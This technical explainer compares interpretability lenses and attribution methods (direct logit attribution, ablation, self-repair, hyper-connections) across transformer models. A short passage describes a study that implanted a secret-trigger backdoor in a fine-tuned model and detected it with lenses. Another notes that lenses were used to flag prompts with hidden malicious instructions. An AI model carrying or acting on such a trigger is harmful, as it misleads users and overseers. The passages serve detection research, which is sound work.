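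On questions with several steps, replacing the intermediate concept's direction changed the output, but replacing the answer's direction always changed it more. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, replacing "France" with another country also partly replaces the answer, so a changed output doesn't prove that the model used "France" as a step. In Claude's middle layers, by contrast, replacing the intermediate concept had the larger effect, which is better evidence for a real intermediate step.

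A much smaller model gave a cleaner result when the lens was used only for reading. The online tutorial *The Jacobian lens* fitted the lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B with 100 prompts, which took about 11 hours on a laptop, and used the paper's prompt sets.

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Several steps | 0.530 | 0.262 |
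| Other languages | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Suggested concepts | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Rhymes | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The last two rows are so close to zero that neither lens is useful for those tasks in this model. A high score doesn't mean the model solved the problem. In a French prompt asking which season follows summer, the Jacobian lens ranked "season" second at layer 16, where the logit lens ranked it outside the top 998. But the model gave "année" (year) a probability of 67 percent and the correct "automne" (autumn) only 2 percent.

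On GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. With its matrices fitted on 30 or 150 sequences, it ranked the model's eventual next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found on Claude, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst predictor of the next token. The Jacobian lens was also worse at ranking the tokens one to five positions further on, which is harder to reconcile with the theory because its derivative explicitly includes later positions. Neither test measured how well the lenses reveal intermediate concepts that the model doesn't output, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the Jacobian lens had less to correct.

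The GPT-2 experiment also shows that ranks can be misleading. Keeping only the largest 1 percent of the matrix's entries made the Jacobian lens score best at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right next token, so a lens can score well by always ranking them high.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) compares the lenses on answers that a model gets wrong. Davide and Collovà gave Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, 125 prompts containing a falsehood, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". The model accepted the falsehood in 29 cases. In layers between 61 and 94 percent of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens ranked the true answer among its top ten tokens in 25 of these cases, and the logit lens did so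 in 21.

With so few cases, a difference of four could easily be chance (p = 0.125). The difference also depends on the cutoff. The four answers that only the Jacobian lens found ranked eighth or ninth with that lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens. With a cutoff of 25, each lens would have found 25 answers. The data support only a small and uncertain advantage for the Jacobian lens in these layers, although Davide and Collovà describe it as dominant. In the first third of the network, each lens found answers that the other missed, which they interpret as noise.

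They also removed the false answer's direction in the 25 cases where the Jacobian lens had found the true answer. The true answer reappeared in 13 cases when they removed the Jacobian lens's direction and in 12 when they removed the logit lens's. Barez and colleagues write that the logit lens and tuned lens are largely useless for interventions. The Minerva result contradicts this for the logit lens, at least in late layers, where its directions are close to the Jacobian lens's.

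### Variants from 2026

Several variants try to reduce noise in early layers. One, the R-lens, changes only how it computes derivatives. It treats the divisor in each normalization as a constant, like the frozen scale in direct logit attribution, and makes similar simplifications inside feedforward layers. This keeps errors from building up over many layers. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the Jacobian lens. It had no advantage in the smallest models tested.

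The J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey developed, uses the same kind of derivative and also changes the average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes the procedure. It sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, computes a separate average derivative for each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with weights:

J++_l = w_1 J_(l,1) + w_2 J_(l,2) + … + w_8 J_(l,8)

The weights are chosen to reveal known intermediate steps on a set of training questions, and clusters that produce incoherent readings get small or negative weights. A high score on similar questions is therefore weaker evidence for this lens than for the Jacobian lens, which is fitted without any answers.

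In a more independent test, the same study fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the prompt, then used the lenses to interpret how the weights had changed. In one case, the trigger made the model talk about whales. When the readings from all layers were combined, the first whale-related token ranked 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the Jacobian lens and first with the J++-lens. The Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens in most single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so they ranked above the whale-related tokens in the combined list. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 such tests. When the study compared the internal states of the original and fine-tuned models instead of their weights, the results for both newer lenses were mixed.

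Gurnee and colleagues propose another variant, the template lens, for concepts longer than one token. It covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that would naturally continue with it, and the method averages the states just before the word would appear. It then subtracts the average over all words and rescales the result to correct for directions in which states vary a lot anyway. On a question whose unspoken step was "photosynthesis", the Jacobian lens could show only "phot", while the template lens showed the full word. Over 126 questions, the Jacobian lens became much less successful as the unspoken word grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

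The template lens is built from states that precede a word, so it has some of the tuned lens's faults. It sometimes skips ahead to the answer, and even at the final layer its top ten words included the model's next word only 67 percent of the time. It also needs a few hundred forward passes for each word. Another variant, the oracle lens, trains two additional models to describe a state in short phrases. It doesn't need a fixed word list, but it takes far more compute.

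### Choosing a lens

These studies seem to disagree largely because they use different measures, and a lens can do well on one and badly on another. Belrose and colleagues and the main GPT-2 test measured how well a lens predicts the next token. The six prompt sets tested whether it reveals a concept that the model uses but doesn't output, and the Minerva study tested whether it reveals an answer that the model failed to output. None of these comparisons reports how often each lens shows a plausible concept that the model is not using, which is what someone reading an unfamiliar prompt most needs to know. Nanda expects many such false positives from the Jacobian lens and recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

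| Question | Lens to use | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| How well does this layer already predict the output? | Tuned lens | Whether b_l alone predicts as well |
| What unspoken concept is present in the middle layers? | Jacobian lens | Whether unrelated prompts give the same tokens |
| What is the model about to say, judging by its late layers? | Logit lens | Whether the reading after the last layer matches the output |
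| Is a particular long word or name present? | Template lens | Whether it is showing the answer instead of a step |
| Which direction should an intervention remove? | Jacobian lens, or logit lens in late layers | Whether removing a random direction has the same effect |

The logit lens is a sensible starting point for a new model because it needs no fitting. If its middle-layer readings are unclear, fitting a Jacobian lens on 10 to 25 prompts is a next step that takes little compute. The tuned lens is worth training to study the prediction itself. For example, Belrose and colleagues used changes in its predictions from layer to layer to detect prompts containing hidden malicious instructions, often with near-perfect accuracy.

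## Testing whether a direct contribution reflects a component's real effect

One can test whether a component matters to a prediction by changing its output, running the rest of the model, and measuring how the logits change. This change often differs from the component's direct contribution, because later components take its output as input, so their outputs change too.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

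In the toy model, feedforward 1, head 2.1 and feedforward 2 all come after head 1.1. The head's output can reach the logits through any combination of these three components or through none of them, which makes eight paths. Four of them are:

- head 1.1 → final stream → logits
- head 1.1 → feedforward 2 → final stream → logits
- head 1.1 → head 2.1 → final stream → logits
- head 1.1 → head 2.1 → feedforward 2 → final stream → logits

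The path that skips all later components is the direct path, and the other seven are indirect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took three definitions from the study of causality to separate them. Each describes how a logit changes when a component's output changes from its real value to a replacement:

- **Total effect:** every later component recomputes its output from the altered stream.
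- **Direct effect:** every other component keeps its output from the real run.
- **Indirect effect:** the component keeps its real output, but later components produce what they would have produced after the replacement.

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, shows the split in one line. With a for a head's output, R(a) for the rest of the final stream, and no normalization,

logits = W_U a + W_U R(a)

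Wendler calls W_U a the direct effect and W_U R(a) the indirect effect. The second name is imprecise because R(a) also contains the embedding and what later components would have written without the head. The head's indirect effect is only the part that depends on the head, W_U R(a) - W_U R(0).

Direct logit attribution computes only W_U a. McGrath and colleagues show that, with the scale frozen, this is the negative of the direct effect of replacing the component's output with zeros.

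The total effect can be very different. Suppose, as before, that feedforward 2 stays inactive without head 1.1. Removing the head then changes the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", which was 2.4, as follows:

| Source of the change | Change in the lead |
|---|---|
| Head 1.1's contribution of -2.0 disappears | +2.0 |
| Feedforward 2's contribution of 2.4 disappears | -2.4 |
| The divisor falls from 5 to 4.30 | +0.32 |
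| Total effect | -0.08 |

Head 1.1 has one of the largest direct contributions in the model, but the prediction is almost the same without it.

### Heads that matter without a direct contribution

A component can also affect the answer with little or no direct contribution. In the name task, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. What they write at that position isn't part of the final stream at "to", where the model predicts the answer, so their direct contribution to the answer is exactly zero. Their information reaches "to" through the four heads in layers 7 and 8 that change the name movers' queries. Those four heads do write at "to", but their output contributes little to the logits directly through W_U.

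Chen and colleagues traced this chain in GPT-2 small with a method described at the end of this section. The highest-ranked of the four heads had a median rank of 1 among all the heads that feed the name movers' queries. The highest-ranked head that detects repeated names also had a median rank of 1 among the heads that feed the values of those four. Ranking heads by direct contribution would have revealed only the name movers at the end of the chain.

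McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger scale in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. Replacing the output of early layers had large total effects on factual answers, although those layers had almost no direct effect.

### Later heads that erase what an earlier head wrote

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components free up space in the residual stream by removing what earlier components wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. In what they call erasure, one component writes a vector, others use it, and a later one reads it and writes its negative.

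They measured how much of a vector b is present in a vector a with the projection ratio:

projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

If a is the residual stream and b is the output of head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2), the ratio is about 1 while the head's output is intact and 0 once it has been removed. On 300 samples of training text, the median ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of layer 2's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2 and together removed a median of 90.7 percent of its output.

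The opposite directions alone don't prove that these heads respond to head 0.2, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the input that the layer 2 heads use to compute their values, and left it in the stream everywhere else. The ratio after those heads was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depends on reading what head 0.2 wrote.

When later heads erase what an earlier head wrote, direct logit attribution counts both the writing and the erasing as contributions. At every position in 30 texts, the researchers computed contributions to the difference between the model's top two predictions. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading head 0.2. The contributions of head 0.2 and of the erasing heads had a correlation of -0.70, and on average the erasing heads canceled 61 percent of head 0.2's contribution. A table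 of these contributions would show one head strongly raising a token's logit and a group of heads strongly lowering it, though much of this is a vector being written and then erased.

Janiak and colleagues also built prompts on which direct contributions are misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and head 0.2 appears to contribute to that preference. But when they gave the head input from 300 unrelated texts, its contribution stayed about the same. The head raises "bottom" relative to "top" whatever the text is about, so its contribution can't be a response to this sentence. The four other heads with the largest contributions on these prompts behaved as expected, with contributions that changed a lot when their input changed.

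The researchers recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, as in the name task, and also using activation patching to measure indirect effects. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model.

### Neighboring layers in newer models

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for a similar pattern in seven families of open models. They computed the cosine similarity between the outputs of every two layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The similarity between neighboring layers was about -0.2 on average and as low as -0.4. At -0.2, if the two outputs have equal length, the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Layers further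 apart did not show this opposition on average.

Random vectors with 4,096 numbers would almost never reach even -0.1. The pattern emerged about a fifth of the way through OLMo's training, so the architecture doesn't guarantee it. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show it.

To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output to between zero and twice its size before the next layer read it. The larger the output, the more strongly the next layer wrote in the opposite direction. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, especially early in the network, which partly made up for the loss. They caution that this compensation may come from a separate mechanism.

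The next layer almost completely reversed some directions in the previous layer's output but strengthened others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They didn't test this explanation directly.

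The study compares whole vectors, so it doesn't show how much of a layer's contribution to a particular logit disappears. Its results are still a reason to compare a layer's contribution with the next layer's before interpreting it. Because GPT-2 lacks the pattern, the many attribution studies of GPT-2 may make direct contributions look more reliable than they are in newer models.

### Self-repair in Chinchilla

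Erasure happens in ordinary runs, while self-repair is a response to an intervention. When researchers disable a component, later components change their outputs and partly make up for the loss. Wang and colleagues first saw this in the name task, where backup heads take over from disabled name movers.

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair with 1,209 factual prompts that their 32-layer Chinchilla model completed correctly. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with the same layer's output from another prompt, and repeated this with 15 different replacement prompts. For most prompts and layers, the right answer's logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, since later layers would lose information too.

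The researchers then compared every layer's direct contribution before and after the replacement and found two causes. When they replaced one attention layer, a single later attention layer often increased its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feedforward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. By layer 23, almost all of the response came from the feedforward layers.

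Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit that is otherwise 0. If a later component always subtracts whatever the first one added, the logit is 0 with or without the first component. If the later component is instead a backup that adds 1 only when the first is missing, the logit is 1 either way. The first component's total effect is zero in both cases, but it supplies the intact model's final logit only in the backup case.

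Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, using several models including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-7B. They define

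self-repair = change in the logit - change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so replacing the head's output raised the logit.

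Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. Because of Pythia's parallel layers, no component comes after these heads, so only the final normalization can respond. With s for the divisor before the replacement and s' for the divisor after it,

change in logit = (s/s' - 1) × original logit + (s/s') × change in direct contribution

A head that helps the prediction usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to shorten the stream and shrink the divisor, which enlarges the remaining contributions. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and s/s' is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21 instead of -0.5, so a 2 percent change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

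Rushing and Nanda report in their results that the normalization makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and over the tokens where the head contributes most. In their discussion, they write instead that it explains up to around 30 percent of the self-repair, which isn't equivalent because self-repair is usually smaller than the direct effect. They capped the ratio for each token between 0 and 100 percent to remove extreme values, and they advise reading the figure as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a precise measurement.

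Much of the remaining self-repair came from a few feedforward neurons that had been canceling the head's output and stopped once that output was removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases examined. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of tokens.

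Rushing and Nanda also question whether backup heads serve only as backups. On general text, the backup heads from the name task sometimes copy names without any intervention. In the name task, they start copying names if they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that several heads can do the same job, and that later ones contribute less when an earlier one has already done it. Not every head has such a substitute. For example, the researchers noticed no self-repair for heads that attend to the previous token, though they didn't test this systematically.

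### The test, step by step

Replacing a component's output is called ablation when the aim is to remove its information, and activation patching when the replacement comes from another run. To compare the result with direct logit attribution:

1. Run the model normally. Store every component's output, the final divisor and all direct contributions to a fixed logit difference.
2. Replace the component's output and let everything after it recompute. The change in the logit difference is the total effect.
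3. Calculate how much the component's own direct contribution changed, using the stored divisor. Subtract this from the total effect to get the self-repair.
4. Make the same replacement again, but give all later components their stored outputs and recompute only the final normalization. This isolates the direct path. The difference from the figure in step 3 is the effect of the divisor.
5. Compare each later component's direct contribution in steps 1 and 2 to find out which ones responded.

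If you also freeze the divisor in step 4, the result should match step 3 apart from rounding, so comparing the two is a good test of the code.

A related method, path patching, tests an indirect path by sending the replaced output only to a chosen later component. For example, it can pass the changed output of a head in layer 8 to the queries of one name mover, while everything else receives the original output. Rushing and Nanda recommend it as a way to disturb the model less than replacing the output everywhere.

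### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

The replacement determines what the test measures. Suppose head 1.1 in the toy model outputs (-1, 4) on the Colosseum prompt, (0, 3) on average over many prompts and (1, 2) on one other prompt. At the frozen scale, the three usual replacements give different changes in its contribution to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome":

| Ablation | New output | New contribution | Change | What the test removes |
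|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | +2.0 | Everything the head writes |
| Mean | (0, 3) | -1.2 | +0.8 | What differs from its average |
| Resampled | (1, 2) | -0.4 | +1.6 | What differs from the other prompt |

Only zero ablation removes exactly what direct logit attribution measures. For the other two, the right comparison for the total effect is the change in the direct contribution, not the original contribution of -2.0. A head that always writes the same vector, as head 0.2 in GELU-4L nearly does for some tokens, can have a large direct contribution but little effect under mean ablation.

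Zero ablation can put the model in a state that no real input would produce. Rushing and Nanda examined one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The normalization divisor shrank on every token with zero ablation, on 99 percent with mean ablation and on 91 percent with resampled ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct contribution was positive. They advise either freezing the normalization during the test or avoiding zero ablation.

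Resampling replaces a head's output with a vector the same head produces on another prompt, but results vary with the prompt chosen. McGrath and colleagues needed many replacements per prompt to get a stable average. The other prompt should have a different answer, because otherwise the new output may support the same token as the old one.

### How to interpret a disagreement

In the table, the total effect is the drop in the logit difference when you remove the component. It should be close to the direct contribution if nothing else in the model changes in response.

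| Direct contribution | Total effect | Likely reason | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Erasure, backup components or a smaller divisor | Check which later contributions changed |
| Near zero | Large | The component acts through later ones | Patch one path at a time |
| Positive | Larger | Later components relied on its output | Patch one path at a time |
| Positive | Negative | Later components overcompensated, or the replacement disrupted the model | Try another kind of ablation |
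| Near zero | Near zero | The component has no role here, or a backup replaces it | Ablate several components together |

You can easily tell erasure from backup by comparing the later components' contributions in the normal and ablated runs. An erasing component's contribution is opposite in sign to the ablated component's in the normal run and shrinks after the ablation, while a backup component contributes little in the normal run and more after the ablation.

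If later components fully make up for the loss of a head with a large direct contribution, whether the head is important depends on the question. The head helped produce this output, so it belongs in an account of how the model reached its answer. But disabling it wouldn't change the model's behavior, so it would be a poor target for an intervention. Rushing and Nanda add that incomplete self-repair is a smaller problem for studies that only need to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out when the test underestimates their importance.

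### Decompositions that include indirect paths

Ablating every component separately takes at least one model run per component. Several methods instead extend the decomposition through the layers, so that a component's contribution also includes its effect through later components. This requires treating some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, work forward. They split the stream at one layer into parts, such as the output of each head, and carry every part through the remaining layers separately. Attention weights, neuron activations and normalization divisors all keep their values from the real run. Attention heads can then process each part separately, but the method needs a rule to share out a neuron's output. If part m alone would give the neuron an input of u_m, its share is

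share of part m = exp(u_m) / (sum of exp(u_k) over all parts k)

The shares can be wrong even though the parts always add up to the model's real state. If two parts give a neuron inputs of 3 and -1, the rule still assigns 2 percent of the neuron's output to the second part, which lowers the neuron's total input. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic and defend it with a test on prompt tokens. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens cut the right answer's probability by 81 percent under this rule, and by 59 percent when each part's share was proportional to its input.

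Researchers tested the scores for heads and neurons by disabling the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked components in Llama-2-7B. Compared with rankings based on gradients or output size, disabling the top components reduced accuracy faster, and disabling the bottom ones reduced it less. This supports the ranking but doesn't show that each score matches the effect of disabling that component alone. The scores also treat attention weights as fixed, so they leave out a component's effect on where other heads attend. For example, the four heads that redirect the name movers' attention would get no credit for doing so.

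UNPACK, which Chen and colleagues introduced in May 2026, works backward from the logit and includes this influence. At each attention head, it divides the credit equally between the queries, keys and values, then passes each share to the earlier components that produced them. It holds the queries fixed while it splits the keys' share, and holds the keys fixed while it splits the queries' share. It also holds the normalization divisors fixed. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, a lower limit on the denominator keeps the credit from becoming enormous, but it also means the credit doesn't always add up exactly.

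On 100 prompts from the name task in GPT-2 small, the method gave the right answer more credit than any other token 97 percent of the time when it followed all three routes, compared with 21 percent when it followed only the keys. However, the equal division between the three routes is a choice and doesn't come from the model.

Chen and colleagues used ablation to check the connection scores that UNPACK starts from, in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored how strongly each component feeds later attention or feedforward layers, then removed its output from the inputs of those layers and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between score and damage was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for feedforward layers. These results validate the connection scores, but they don't test the final credit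 that UNPACK assigns for a particular answer after many steps back through the network.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) provide that kind of test for a similar backward method in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. The method starts with the answer token's row of W_U and finds, layer by layer, the direction in the stream that would raise the token's logit through the later layers. It takes attention weights and activations from the real run and approximates how they would respond to a change in input. A component's score is the dot product of its output with that direction.

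On 200 prompts from the name task, the researchers compared the scores of all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B with the results of activation patching. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among heads with a clear effect, the rank correlation was 0.91 and the signs always agreed. The rank correlation over all heads was 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise.

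The method scores a single logit, so it can miss heads that help by lowering the logits of competing tokens. Jantsch and colleagues also compared it with DePass on film reviews, where the evidence for the answer is spread over many words. They kept only the tokens each method ranked highest and measured how well the model preserved its original prediction. DePass scored 70, lower than the 86 for randomly chosen tokens, and their method scored nearly 100.

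The backward method is fast enough for a first selection of heads. On a set of long passages, it took 129 seconds, while activation patching took 5,371 seconds. It missed 6 of the top 20 heads, so it makes sense to ablate considerably more heads than you expect to need. Backup heads still require a separate search, because a head that writes almost nothing in the real run gets almost no credit from these methods and shows up only after an ablation.

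## Applying the decomposition to models with other residual designs

The standard sum requires a model to add every component's output to one stream and to leave that stream alone between layers. Several designs break one of these conditions. In most of them, the final state is still a sum of the same outputs, but each output has a weight:

final state = c_0 x_0 + c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + …

Here f_i is the output of one sublayer, meaning an attention layer or a feedforward layer counted separately. In a standard model, every weight is 1. Where the weights depend on the input, the analysis takes them from the real run and holds them constant, like the frozen scale s. With W' for the unembedding matrix with the gain folded in, the direct contribution of a sublayer is

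c_i W' f_i / s

### Small changes to the standard layer

| Change | Does the sum hold? | What to freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each addition | Yes, with rescaled parts | The divisor of every later normalization |
| Normalization of a sublayer's output before the addition | Yes | That divisor, to split attention into heads |
| Attention and feedforward in parallel | Yes | Nothing extra |
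| Mixture of experts | Yes | The router's weights, to split by expert |
| Capped logits | Only before the cap | Each token's ratio of capped to uncapped logit |

**Normalization after each addition.** The original transformer and BERT normalize the stream itself every time they add something to it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper-Connections*, show that, apart from centering and the learned gain, this step multiplies the old stream and the new output by the same number. An output therefore passes through every normalization from its own addition to the last one, K:

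contribution of f_i = W_U (g_i ⊙ … ⊙ g_K ⊙ f_i) / (s_i × … × s_K)

Early outputs shrink the most. If the toy model normalized its stream after each complete layer and its components still wrote the same vectors, the divisors would be 5 and 5.46. The embedding would then be divided by 27.3 in total, while layer 2's outputs would be divided only by 5.46.

**Normalization before the addition.** OLMo 2, a family of open models, leaves the stream alone and normalizes what each sublayer adds to it. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, give the update as

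x_l = x_(l-1) + Norm(F(x_(l-1)))

where l counts sublayers. The normalized output is the vector that enters the sum, so whole sublayers need no special treatment. To split attention, multiply each head's output by this normalization's gain and divide it by its frozen divisor. The heads in a layer then depend on one another even in their direct effects. If all of them doubled their outputs, the layer would add the same vector as before.

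**Mixture of experts.** The largest model in *Attention Residuals* (2026) sends each token to 8 of 256 experts and to one shared expert, so a feedforward output is the sum of nine vectors. Each expert's vector, multiplied by its recorded router weight, has its own direct contribution. This split leaves out the indirect effect an earlier component can have by changing which experts the router picks.

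**Capped logits.** Some models, including Gemma 2, limit the size of their logits with a smooth function:

capped logit = c × tanh(logit / c)

The contributions add up to the uncapped logit. The cap preserves the ranking of tokens but compresses their differences. With c = 30, logits of 25 and 20 become 20.5 and 17.5, so a lead of 5 shrinks to 3. Adding the same amount to every logit before the cap also changes the probabilities, which it would not do without a cap. If both logits were 10 higher, the lead after the cap would be only 1.8. Centering W' before the cap would therefore change the model's probabilities. The safest approach is to attribute the uncapped difference and report the capped one next to it.

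### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance introduced them to let a model learn how strongly its layers connect. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek published a more stable version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash models use mHC with four streams, according to the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

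Let X_l be a matrix with one row per stream, and let l again count sublayers. The update is

X_(l+1) = H_res X_l + H_post^T F(H_pre X_l)

H_pre contains four weights that combine the streams into one input vector for the sublayer, F. H_post contains four weights that set how much of F's output goes to each stream. H_res, the mixer, is a 4-by-4 matrix that blends the existing streams. In mHC as DeepSeek uses it, the model computes all three for each token from the current streams.

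With f_l for the sublayer's output and H_l for its mixer, two updates give

X_2 = H_1 H_0 X_0 + H_1 H_post,0^T f_0 + H_post,1^T f_1

The second mixer multiplies the first output because that output was already in the streams when the second update came. Continuing through all L sublayers gives

X_L = (H_(L-1) … H_0) X_0 + sum over l of (H_(L-1) … H_(l+1)) H_post,l^T f_l

Each component's output is multiplied by every later mixer before it reaches the final residual state. If we hold the mixers and write weights at their values from the real run, the final state is a sum of fixed terms, and we can still apply the unembedding to each term separately.

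The model must first merge the streams into one vector. Zhu and colleagues add them up, then apply the final normalization and the unembedding matrix. Oldenburg and colleagues average them, which makes no difference after normalization. They also tried a merge with learned weights and found little change in performance. An analysis of DeepSeek V4 should take the merge from the model's released code, because it affects every contribution. With u for the row of merge weights,

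c_l = u (H_(L-1) … H_(l+1)) H_post,l^T

The coefficient c_l is a single number because the mixers blend whole streams without combining different dimensions within a stream. They therefore change how much of an output arrives but not which tokens it favors. All heads in a sublayer share the same c_l, and a head's direct contribution is c_l W' a_(l,h) / s.

The formula simplifies further for mHC. Its mixers have no negative entries, and every row and column sums to 1. Because each column sums to 1, a mixer moves content between streams without changing the total. If the merge weights all streams equally, the mixers therefore don't affect c_l, which is the sum of the four write weights up to a common factor.

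For example, suppose a model with two streams writes head 1.1's output, (-1, 4), to them with weights 1 and 0.5. A later mixer replaces each stream with 75 percent of itself plus 25 percent of the other. The streams then hold 0.875 and 0.625 times the output, which still add up to 1.5. If the merge used only the first stream, the head's weight would be 0.875, but leaving out the mixer would wrongly give 1.

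With an equal merge, the sum of the streams also behaves like an ordinary residual stream, to which each sublayer adds a weighted output. Applying the logit lens to that sum gives a true partial total. This holds only approximately in practice, because mHC enforces its constraint with a limited number of rescaling steps. It doesn't hold for the original hyper-connections, whose mixers are unconstrained, or for *oHC* (2026), which uses rotation matrices, so those designs need the full product of mixers.

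Zhu and colleagues computed these weights for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with the original design. The token embedding fed into most layers but contributed almost nothing to the final state. The model often stored long-lasting information with a positive weight in one stream and a negative weight in another, so that it canceled when the streams were added. Standard models with a shared embedding matrix must use their components to remove the current token from the prediction, but this model can also do so by canceling it across streams. With mHC's nonnegative mixers and an equal merge, the embedding always keeps its full weight, so components must cancel it, as in standard models.

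### How DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its four streams

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured all three sets of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters. They ran 512 passages of 1,024 tokens and recorded the weights at each of the 86 sublayers. To count the streams in use, they scaled the four weights so that they added up to 1 and computed

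effective number of streams = 1 / (p_1² + p_2² + p_3² + p_4²)

The result is 1 if one stream has all the weight and 4 if the weights are equal. It averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. Stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0 to 21, while stream 2 or 3 had it at 36 of the 42 later sublayers. The main stream for writing differed from the main stream for reading at 38 percent of sublayers.

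The mixers blended streams mostly in the first half of the network. After one last burst of mixing in layer 22, they were close to the identity matrix, which carries each stream forward unchanged. Zhao and colleagues then changed the weights without retraining the model and measured its perplexity on web text.

| Change | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Identity mixers in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
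| Identity mixers in layers 0–21 | 41.4% |
| Average mixer at each sublayer in layers 0–21 | 0.2% |
| Only the three largest read or write weights | 2.4% or 2.7% |
| Only the two largest read or write weights | 12.1% or 14.0% |

For a component in the second half, the product of later mixers is nearly the identity, so the component's weight depends almost entirely on H_post and the merge. For earlier components, the mixers also matter if the merge gives the streams unequal weights. Using average mixers had little effect on the model's predictions, which suggests that a fixed set of matrices could replace the token-by-token ones. However, errors in individual contributions could cancel in the predictions. Each matrix has only 16 entries, so it is easy to record the real ones and avoid this problem.

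The 41 percent increase is consistent with the result that mixers drop out under an equal merge, because that result concerns only direct contributions. Changing an early mixer also changes the input to every later sublayer, so the damage can come entirely from indirect effects. A table of direct contributions would not show that the early mixers are important.

An analysis can't ignore the other two streams, even when the count is about two. Keeping only the two largest write weights for each token cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 96 to 58 percent. The streams used least also differ between sublayers. In addition, the count uses weights scaled to add up to 1, so it doesn't reflect their actual total, which determines a component's direct contribution when the streams are merged with equal weights.

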